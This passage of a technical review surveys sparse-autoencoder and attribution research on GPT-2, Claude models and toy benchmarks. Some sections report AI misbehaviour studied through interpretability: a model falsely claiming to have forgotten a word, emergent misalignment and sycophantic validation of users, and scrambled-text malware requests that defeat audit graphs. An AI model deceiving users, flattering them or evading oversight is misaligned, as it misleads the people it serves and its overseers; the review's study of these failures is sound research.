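- gradient times input, which is the first-order estimate with a mean baseline

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to predict a review's sentiment from the latents at its last token. They used three methods to attribute the probes' outputs to the latents. To measure the latents' effects, they steered GPT-2 with each of 116 latents and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

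For the neural-network probe, the methods' rankings of the latents by importance correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.03, none distinguishable from zero.

It is unsurprising that the three methods agree, because they all combine the difference between a latent's activation and the same baseline with the behaviour of the same probe. For the logistic probe they are mathematically identical, so they agree perfectly whatever the model does. If the target or the baseline is a poor choice, all three will be wrong. Comparing the methods is therefore useful for catching programming mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for changing the latents.

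Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. In 100 pairs they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted the only sentiment word. They checked whether SHAP ranked the latents whose activations had changed above randomly chosen ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a changed latent ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

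They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. Two aspects of the experimental design could also explain the difference. First, the probe reads only the last token, and an inserted clause always ends there, while a deleted word may have been anywhere in the sentence. Second, the baseline is each latent's mean activation. If a latent is inactive after the deletion, the logistic probe's attribution for the edited sentence is the probe's weight on that latent times the difference between zero and the latent's mean activation, which is close to zero for a latent that rarely fires. A matched-prompt baseline would have captured the missing activation, but it would also have made the test almost circular, because the scores would have depended directly on the changes they were supposed to detect.

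The measure was also imperfect, since GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in only 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Guo and colleagues found that attributions predict the effects of interventions, while Xie and Al-Moubayed found that they mostly don't. These findings seem to conflict, but the experiments differed in nearly every choice needed to define an attribution.

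| | Guo and colleagues | Xie and Al-Moubayed |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the attribution | Log-probability of the model's answer | Output of a sentiment probe |
| Measured target | The same log-probability | GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus "awful" |
| Baseline | Zero in the main ablation test | Mean over 100 reviews |
| Positions | The same for the attribution and the edit | Last token for the attribution; last token or all tokens for the edit |
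| Reconstruction error | Held fixed | Left out |
| Scores | One per prompt | Mostly averages over 2,000 reviews |

The change of target is the most important difference. The gradient of the probe's output contains no information about GPT-2's later layers, which turn the activation at layer 7 into logits. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured GPT-2's own logits to find out whether the attributions were informative about the language model. That is a reasonable question, and the attributions seem not to be very informative about it. But the experiment tests whether a probe and GPT-2 use the same latents, so even a perfect attribution of the probe could fail it.

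The probe results of Guo and colleagues support this explanation. They used different probes from Xie and Al-Moubayed, but in both studies, predictions based on a probe matched the model's behavior poorly. Only Guo and colleagues also computed the gradient of the quantity they measured, and predictions based on that gradient worked.

Averaging is another likely cause, especially of the failure to predict direction. For the logistic probe, the average score of latent $j$ under all three methods is

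$$w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - b_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the latent's mean activation over 2,000 test reviews and $b_j$ is its mean over the 100 baseline reviews. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the means is just sampling noise, and its sign is essentially random. These scores would have had trouble predicting the direction of an effect on any target.

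The probe's weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, much better than the scores computed from them. With a baseline of zero, the scores would have kept the sign of the weights, since activations are never negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed also computed scores for individual sentences, where this problem is smaller. Among latents active in the sentence, these scores had average correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 with the direction of the effects for the two probes. This is better than the averaged scores but still poor, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

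The mismatch in token positions seems to matter less. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered only at the last token instead of every token, the correlation with the size of the effects rose from 0.24 to 0.26 for the logistic probe and from 0.21 to 0.28 for SHAP on the other probe.

The disagreement is therefore probably not about gradient-based attribution itself. A direct test would be to compute the gradient of GPT-2's "wonderful" minus "awful" logit at layer 7, score the same 116 latents, and compare the scores with the same measured effects. The correlation would probably be high, because gradients predicted single ablations on GPT-2 well. A low correlation would be a serious problem for the conclusions of Guo and colleagues.

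### Top latents that explain little

Even accurate scores may explain a prediction poorly. In a LessWrong post, David describes trying to reproduce the circuit method of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 Small and use it to explain individual predictions. For each of five prompts, David checked which tokens the highest-scoring latent promoted.

The top latent matched the model's most likely next token for only two of the five prompts. It promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top latent promoted surnames of various people called Michael, while the model gave "Jordan" a probability of 81%. For "Make America Great", it promoted capitalized transition words, and for "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", it promoted tokens associated with computer code.

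Tracing the graph backwards didn't help much. The latents that contributed most to the closing-parenthesis latent included two with no clear meaning and one that seemed to concern casual exclamations. The exclamation latent also contributed to the latent for "question". David complains that the graph shows which latents contributed but not why the model produced the answer.

Five prompts are very few, and looking only at the top latent is a harsh test. Marks and colleagues needed about 100 nodes to recover most of Pythia's preference in a simple grammatical task, so the largest contributor may account for only a small part of a prediction. A latent for the surnames of famous Michaels seems like a useful part of an explanation for "Jordan", even if other latents are needed to narrow the choice. David's target was the prediction loss, which depends on the logits of all the tokens. Using the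 difference between the logits of "Jordan" and "Carter" instead might have put a more specific latent at the top.

The latents in earlier layers that nobody could interpret are a harder problem. The scores are not David's main complaint, since David accepts that removing a latent with a clear meaning usually has a sensible effect on the logits. A different target might improve the top of the list, but it would not make those earlier latents interpretable. David expects cross-layer transcoders to do better because they approximate the model's computation across many layers at once, whereas each SAE in the replication covered a single point in the model.

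## Developers' reports on their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained dictionaries on their own models, whose activations outsiders can't record, and published some of the results. Anthropic's results show that SAEs and attribution work well enough to be useful on models in commercial use, though readers can't check much of the evidence.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The SAEs read the residual stream halfway through the model, where the team expected to find abstract features. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

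| Latents | Share that were dead | Live latents, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of the dead latents may be rare, since a latent that fires once in 50 million tokens would usually be counted as dead.

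The best-known latent activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images. For each of four latents, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the latent's description. Nearly all the texts with strong activations matched, while those with weak activations matched less well. The team found it harder to measure how often a latent fails to activate when its subject appears.

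They chose those four latents because their meanings were clear. In a fairer sample of 100 random latents, Opus could predict activations from a description better than it could for 100 random neurons. Most of the latents sampled from the narrowest dictionary were also not copies of individual neurons. In that random sample, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

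Some latents are abstract. One fires on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the researchers set it to three times its maximum activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

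Another latent fires on functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. Raising it to five times its maximum made the model give 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. This is fairly convincing because 3 is the sum of 1 and 2.

### Attribution and ablation on two prompts

Templeton and colleagues also used attribution, with a baseline of zero, to find the latents behind particular answers. One prompt was:

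> John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels

The target was the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". Attribution and ablation gave the same top two latents, one that fires when someone wants to be alone and one that fires on expressions of sadness. By contrast, the latents with the highest average activation included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

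A harder prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, with "Sacramento" minus "Albany" as the target. The five latents with the largest ablation effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the facts a person would use to answer. Ranking latents by activation would have made most of these hard to find, since the Lakers latent came 70th, the California one 97th and the Los Angeles one 162nd.

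The researchers ablated every active latent on both prompts to compare the attributions with the real effects. The correlation with those effects was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation. The attribution figure is within the range Guo and colleagues later found for single ablations on four open models, although the two studies pooled their data differently.

To test whether the latents were specific to the question, the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead. The Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects on the answer, "Boston", but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. A latent that was simply active whenever the text was about basketball in Los Angeles would probably have had about the same effect on both answers.

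These results come from only two prompts, and Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". With some other baseline tokens, the top latents were related to trivia questions or places in general. They suspect that these latents led the model to name a city rather than something else. On some other prompts, the method found only latents for the words of the prompt or for the answer. The intermediate steps may have happened in layers before or after the one they studied.

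### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the widest sparse autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase that named it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers could have missed a latent that ranked below the top five or had a poor description, so 60% may be a little low. Even so, the dictionary clearly lacked latents for many concepts the model had learned.

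Whether a concept got its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. In a dictionary with $N$ live latents, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent if it appeared slightly less than once in $N$ tokens. For the widest dictionary, that frequency was slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

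This is a problem for anyone using SAEs to look for rare dangers, because how often a concept appears in text is a poor guide to how much it matters to the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues thought Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding them all with the methods of the time would have taken much more computing power than training Sonnet.

A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. An attribution would then divide the city's effect between those two latents, and neither label would mention New York City.

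### Latents for deception and other risks

Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, flattery, insecure code, biological weapons and other subjects relevant to safety. They warn against inferring much from this, because a model trained on a large part of the internet, which includes many stories about liars, can represent lying without tending to lie.

Similar caution applies when interpreting latents that are active on questions about the model itself. When its developers asked Sonnet how it felt or what was going on in its head, the active latents included ones for insincere replies that all is well, for ghosts and souls, and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The same latents could be active while a model explains that it has no feelings and means no harm.

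In one example directly relevant to safety, a user asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, and its reply began with "I". The latent that contributed most to "cannot" as the next word fires on drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. This is plausibly part of the explanation for the refusal, but the attribution covers only one word of one reply.

The demonstrations that attracted more attention used steering. In one, the user asked the model to forget a word, and the model falsely claimed to have done so. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Raising this latent to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't really forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also made it answer truthfully.

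Interesting results usually required activations outside the range seen in training, typically up to ten times a latent's maximum. Templeton and colleagues suspect this was because they changed one latent at a time, while related latents normally fire together. Like all steering experiments, these do not show how much either latent contributed to the original lie.

They also compared steering by latents with a simpler method that needs no SAE. It subtracts the activations on one or two negative examples from those on one or two positive ones and steers with the difference. The simpler method worked in two of seven cases, but the researchers had picked only cases in which the latent worked, so the comparison could not have shown the simpler method doing better. They say that it might do as well or better with more examples.

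### OpenAI's search for latents behind misbehaviour

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to find out why a model sometimes gives bad answers. An earlier OpenAI method compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset), and steered with the latents whose activations differed most. But that method requires two closely related models, and a latent's activation can change a lot without causing the bad behaviour.

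Their newer method requires only one model, because it ranks latents by the difference in attribution between a bad and a good completion of the same prompt. They compute attribution only at the prompt tokens, where the model's activations are the same for both completions, so any difference in a latent's attribution comes entirely from the gradient. The scores show which latents, active before the model began to answer, favoured the bad completion over the good one. A latent that first became active partway through the answer would not get a score.

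They tried this on two kinds of misbehaviour:

- **Emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave much more widely. The model had learned to give inaccurate health information, and they sampled 35 pairs of completions.
- **Undesirable validation**, in which a model endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They sampled 148 pairs.

The team typically uses an SAE with 2 million latents, too many to steer with one by one, so in each study they kept the 100 with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

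They then steered with every latent on both lists, pushing the misaligned model away from its bad behaviour and the aligned model towards it. GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, in either direction, than the other list, and the average change was larger. They also compared these effects with the range typical of random latents.

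These results suggest that attribution is a better way to choose latents for such tests than activation differences. They don't show why, because the two lists also came from different sources, one from pairs of completions and the other from a comparison of two models.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. It was also the most effective latent on either list at steering an aligned model towards each kind of misbehaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, because the first aligned model had shown no misaligned behaviour, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

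The latent that Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" feature promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". It fires most strongly on heated political writing, and steering with it produces aggressive and sometimes violent rhetoric.

The 53% comes from steering a different model, so it doesn't measure how much of the misaligned model's behaviour this latent caused. Also, if a latent makes a model rant, a grader may call the answers misaligned because of their tone, whatever the model advises. Grading tone and substance separately would be worthwhile, especially since the same latent increased two kinds of misbehaviour that seem to have little in common.

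Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions the model itself produced. Attribution is supposed to explain why the model wrote something, and there is no such explanation for a passage that a researcher pasted in or another model wrote.

### Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku across layers

The studies of Sonnet and of misaligned completions each attribute an output to latents at one layer, without showing how those latents arose. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for following a computation through a whole model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

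The method replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which for Haiku had 30 million latents in total. If $a^{k}$ are the activations of the latents at layer $k$, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k}$$

The model with these estimates in place of its MLPs is called the replacement model.

The replacement model only roughly approximates the original. For a small 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for development, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were moderately hard, since the researchers kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

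To explain a particular answer, the developers correct their copy of the model for that prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original model, but it would do so even if the transcoder were useless.

The resulting graph is linear, like those of Ge and colleagues, but keeps the errors as nodes. The researchers prune it and group similar latents by hand. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

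#### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path also connects Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the latents for naming a capital changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents found on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

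The swap is better evidence than the suppression because damaging a model can change its answer in many ways but will rarely make it name the capital of the inserted state. Swaps with places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger edit, perhaps because those latents fit less naturally into this computation.

In another example, Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Steering against these latents and towards one for "green" changed the prediction for the last word, but only when the researchers steered at the line break. They found such latents in about half of the poems they tried. In the other poems, either Haiku didn't plan the rhyme or the transcoder failed to capture the latents for it.

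#### How well the graphs predict interventions

The interventions on latents are only partly independent of the graph. Researchers fix the activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on latents before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the direct effects in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, and they treat changes in the model's output as the most important test.

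Ameisen and colleagues also report more systematic tests. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first changed the second. They also made the same edits in the corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got much worse over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for the next few steps than for a long chain. Larger dictionaries were worse at predicting the size of the changes.

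A simpler graph can also be less faithful. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in layer 1. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original model does build up the signal step by step.

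The dictionary for Haiku was also less accurate than the one for the 18-layer model. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5%, even though it had three times as many latents and more of them active per token (235 compared with 88). Someone who tested only the small model would have overestimated how well the method reconstructs a production model.

#### Where the graphs fail

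Lindsey and colleagues found that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes and a biased sample, which shows that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Treating attention patterns as fixed is one of the main reasons attribution graphs fail. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a latent marked that option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step happened in the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

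Other failures come from the dictionary. When a user asked for malicious software using scrambled capitals and misspellings, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace how the model had recognized the request. This is discouraging for audits, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards have good reason to write strange text.

The graphs also leave out inactive latents. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which other latents suppress when the question is about someone well known. If the model invents a fact, the reason may be that these latents stayed off, which the standard graph doesn't show. Researchers can add such latents by hand, but only if they know which ones to look for.

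Even readable latents can be too narrow to show a general pattern. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents became more specific as the dictionary grew, so a wider dictionary may make general patterns harder to see, even though it captures more of the computation.

Labels can be wrong as well. When the researchers tested addition latents on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one latent as active for any sum ending in 5, when it was active for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as refusals, where no complete test exists.

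### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't repeat these ablations, try the same latents on other prompts or retrain the dictionaries to see whether the latents reappear. Anthropic treats Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary for safety and competitive reasons, so Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer.

Anthropic published many of the texts that activate its latents, along with interactive versions of the Haiku graphs. Readers can use these to argue that a label is wrong, but they can't test what the latent does.

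The unreported cases may matter more than the missing weights. If researchers steer with 50 latents and describe only the eight most striking results, readers will overestimate how often steering works, even if every result is accurate. The success rate of a quarter for the Haiku graphs is therefore valuable, although it depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as insight. Templeton and colleagues give no comparable rate for their steering demonstrations.

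A developer could let outside researchers test its attributions without releasing the model. The researchers could submit prompts, targets and baselines, and the developer could compute the attributions, ablate the top latents and some random ones, and publish every result. This would give a success rate on cases the developer had not chosen, though it would not show whether the dictionary had missed something important.

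## Toy experiments where the true features are known

To tell whether a dictionary has missed or distorted a feature, researchers need to know which features it should contain. Nobody knows this for a language model, but researchers do know it for artificial data they generate themselves.

### Building and scoring a toy

Many toys go back to the small network of Elhage and colleagues. Its input is a vector $s$ with one entry per feature, most of them zero, and the network compresses this vector and tries to rebuild it:

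$$h = Ws, \qquad s' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The hidden vector $h$ has fewer entries than $s$, so the features have to share dimensions. Other researchers test SAEs by training one on $h$ and comparing its decoder directions with the columns of $W$, which are the true feature directions.

A simpler method is to generate the activations directly, without a network, by choosing random directions $w_i$ and adding up a few of them in varying amounts, $x = \sum_i a_i w_i$. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, uses between 3,072 and 12,288 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. With this method, the experimenter chooses both the features and their arrangement.

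A common score for recovery is the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the feature it matches best. The average score depends on whether several latents can match the same feature. Suppose two features are at right angles and both latents point along the first. The average is 1 if both latents can match that feature, even though the SAE missed the other one, and 0.5 if each feature can match only one latent. The score also depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with both, while in 768 dimensions a random direction's best match among 16,384 features is typically about 0.15.

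A latent can also point in the right direction but fire at the wrong times. Researchers measure this with precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present), recall (the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Attribution needs both the direction and the firing to be right, but tuning an SAE for one may not help the other. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), directions and firing were most accurate at different values of L0 in one synthetic study.

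### Learning "red circle" instead of "red" and "circle"

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) studied data in which features always come in pairs. The data can be pictured as objects that are either red or green and either circles or squares. The four true features are the two colours and the two shapes, and colour is independent of shape. The toy network stored them in two dimensions, with red and green at opposite ends of one axis and circle and square at opposite ends of the other.

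SAEs trained on this network mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "red circle". This happens because the sparsity penalty in these SAEs is the sum of the activations. If an object is red with strength $A$ and a circle with strength $A$, separate latents add $2A$ to the penalty, but a single latent along the diagonal adds only $\sqrt{2}A$, about $1.41A$.

Commenters on the post objected that the SAEs had not failed. When colour and shape always have the same strength, every data point lies on a diagonal, and the data gives no reason to consider colours and shapes more fundamental than their combinations. Anders agreed that in this version the true features of the data were not the ones the team had claimed.

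Letting the two strengths vary independently is a fairer test, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly in this version. The points fill a square, and other methods, such as independent component analysis, could in principle recover the original axes. But the diagonals still give a slightly lower sparsity penalty. For strengths $a$ and $b$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the penalty is $a + b$ with separate latents, which averages 1, and $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$ with diagonal latents, which averages about 0.94.

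Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of the objects had only a colour or only a shape. Some SAEs found the true features, but others still learned combinations. The penalty can't fully explain those combinations, because by the same calculation it averages about 0.63 for the true features and about 0.77 for the diagonals. Some of the SAEs probably got stuck in a poor solution during training. One commenter suspected this, because such tiny SAEs have very few parameters to adjust.

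It is unclear how much of this applies to larger dictionaries. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 20 features but 100 combinations, and each combination would appear in only one object in 100. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features there, and Anders mentioned early results in which larger dictionaries did better. Combinations that occur very often could still be a problem.

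### Absorption in a toy

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a failure that does carry over to language models. They trained an SAE with four latents on four features placed at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. They then made a single change, letting one feature occur only when another was also present. In the same way, the word "short" can't appear without the feature "starts with S" also being present.

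The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The table compares this solution with the intended one on the word "short", assuming each feature has strength 1. The attributions use a baseline of zero and assume the model is naming the word's first letter, so the target rises by 1 per unit along the "starts with S" direction and doesn't change along the "short" direction.

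| On the word "short" | Intended solution | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the "starts with S" latent | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the "short" latent | 1 | 1 |
| Decoder direction of the "short" latent | "short" | "short" + "starts with S" |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity cost | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution to the "starts with S" latent | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution to the "short" latent | 0 | 1 |

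Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but absorption has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues prove this for the range of solutions between the two. If the SAE absorbs a fraction $\delta$ of the general feature, the penalty on "short" is $2 - \delta$, which is lowest when $\delta$ is 1. In their proof, the decoder direction grows longer as it absorbs more. Many SAEs fix its length at 1, so with full absorption the activation of the "short" latent has to rise to 1.41, but the penalty is still lower than 2.

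The attributions in the last column add up to the right total, and they would pass an ablation test because removing the "short" latent lowers the target by 1. But a person reading the list would conclude that the model used the word's identity, when it used the first letter.

Absorption also occurs under less idealized conditions. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1. They also found a weaker form of absorption when the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time.

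### Absorption in real models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by prompting it for the first letters of words. A narrow Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S (F1 of 0.81). This latent doesn't fire on "short", although the model can give that word's first letter. A latent for the word "short" fires instead.

To check that this latent had absorbed the first letter, they compared it with a linear probe trained to detect words starting with S. The latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation on "short" was about five times the main latent's usual level, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually does. Ablating it had a much larger effect on the answer than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared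 when they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, which is strong evidence because it shows which part of the latent affected the answer.

To measure how often this happens, they took words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the first-letter latents fired. They then counted those where a single other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, was clearly responsible for the answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so training a larger one doesn't solve the problem.

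The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to later positions. First letters are unusually easy to study because anyone can label them, but for a feature such as deception, nobody knows how often a more specific latent fires instead of the general one.

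### Larger synthetic benchmarks

A toy model with four features is weak evidence of what happens with thousands, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger one in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 features belong to hierarchies in which a more specific feature can occur only with its parent. About 34 features are active at a time.

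They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to detect these features more accurately than the SAEs did. The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so general features tend to get their own latents.

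These SAEs reconstructed the data poorly. The best reconstructions came from SAEs that use matching pursuit, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matching pursuit selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the features less well, because they were using the accidental overlap between features to reduce the error. A language model's true features are unknown, so people would see the better reconstruction without being able to check directly whether the features had been recovered.

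Rankings of SAE types are less reliable than this general lesson. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features worst of the four types it tested. With 20 active latents, their average similarity to the true features was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK. *Sanity Checks* reused the training settings from its own synthetic experiments and used a somewhat different matching score, and either could explain the disagreement. Until someone trains and scores both sets of SAEs the same way, the benchmark doesn't show which type is best.

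Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. Its features are exactly linear, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on it is very unlikely to work on a real model. This reasoning holds if real data is at least as hard in other respects, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. If real features are less correlated than the artificial ones, an SAE could do worse on the benchmark than on the model.

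### Partial truth in real models

Some tasks fall between toy experiments and ordinary language modeling, because researchers know some of what the model has to represent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used one that earlier work had studied closely in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The attributes that matter are the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of them comes first.

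From these attributes they built a supervised dictionary, meaning one based on labels. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on such prompts minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They reconstruct any activation as the overall average plus three of these vectors. To change the answer from Mary to Alex inside the model, they subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for Alex. If the edit works, the model makes the same prediction as when they insert the real activation from a prompt about Alex.

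This dictionary did well at preserving the model's performance and at changing single attributes, so Makelov and colleagues used it as a standard for judging SAEs. ReLU SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind preserved performance well, but those trained on general web text didn't. Both were poor at changing attributes. TopK SAEs trained on the task came close to the supervised dictionary, even when the edit removed just one latent and added another.

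Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, which guards against mistaking composed features for separate ones. An SAE could have one latent for each combination of two names and their order. Swapping one such latent for another would change the answer even though the SAE had not separated the names from their order, but the swap would also overwrite everything else the latent encoded.

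The main limitation is that the researchers chose the attributes, so an SAE that divides the task differently could score worse even if it is closer to what GPT-2 does. Makelov and colleagues reduce this risk by not requiring latents to match their vectors one to one, and by using attributes that earlier experiments had linked to the model's computation. The sentences also follow a few templates, so a good result is weak evidence about how an SAE would do on ordinary text.

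In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) use attribution patching to automate the search for the right places in the model, which took previous researchers a lot of work. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, score the connections between attention heads, and build supervised dictionaries at the highest-scoring sites. On GPT-2 Small, these dictionaries changed the intended attribute in over 90% of cases. They also worked on a simpler pattern-copying task in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

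The public SAEs did much worse. On GPT-2, changing 16 latents often failed to alter the prediction as intended, and on Gemma it worked in 40% to 50% of cases on the copying task. Some of the failures could come from how Venhoff and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the residual stream to the outputs of single attention heads. They chose latents that pointed in a similar direction and fitted new amounts for them. On the first task, however, the results resembled those that Makelov and colleagues got from SAEs trained on web text.

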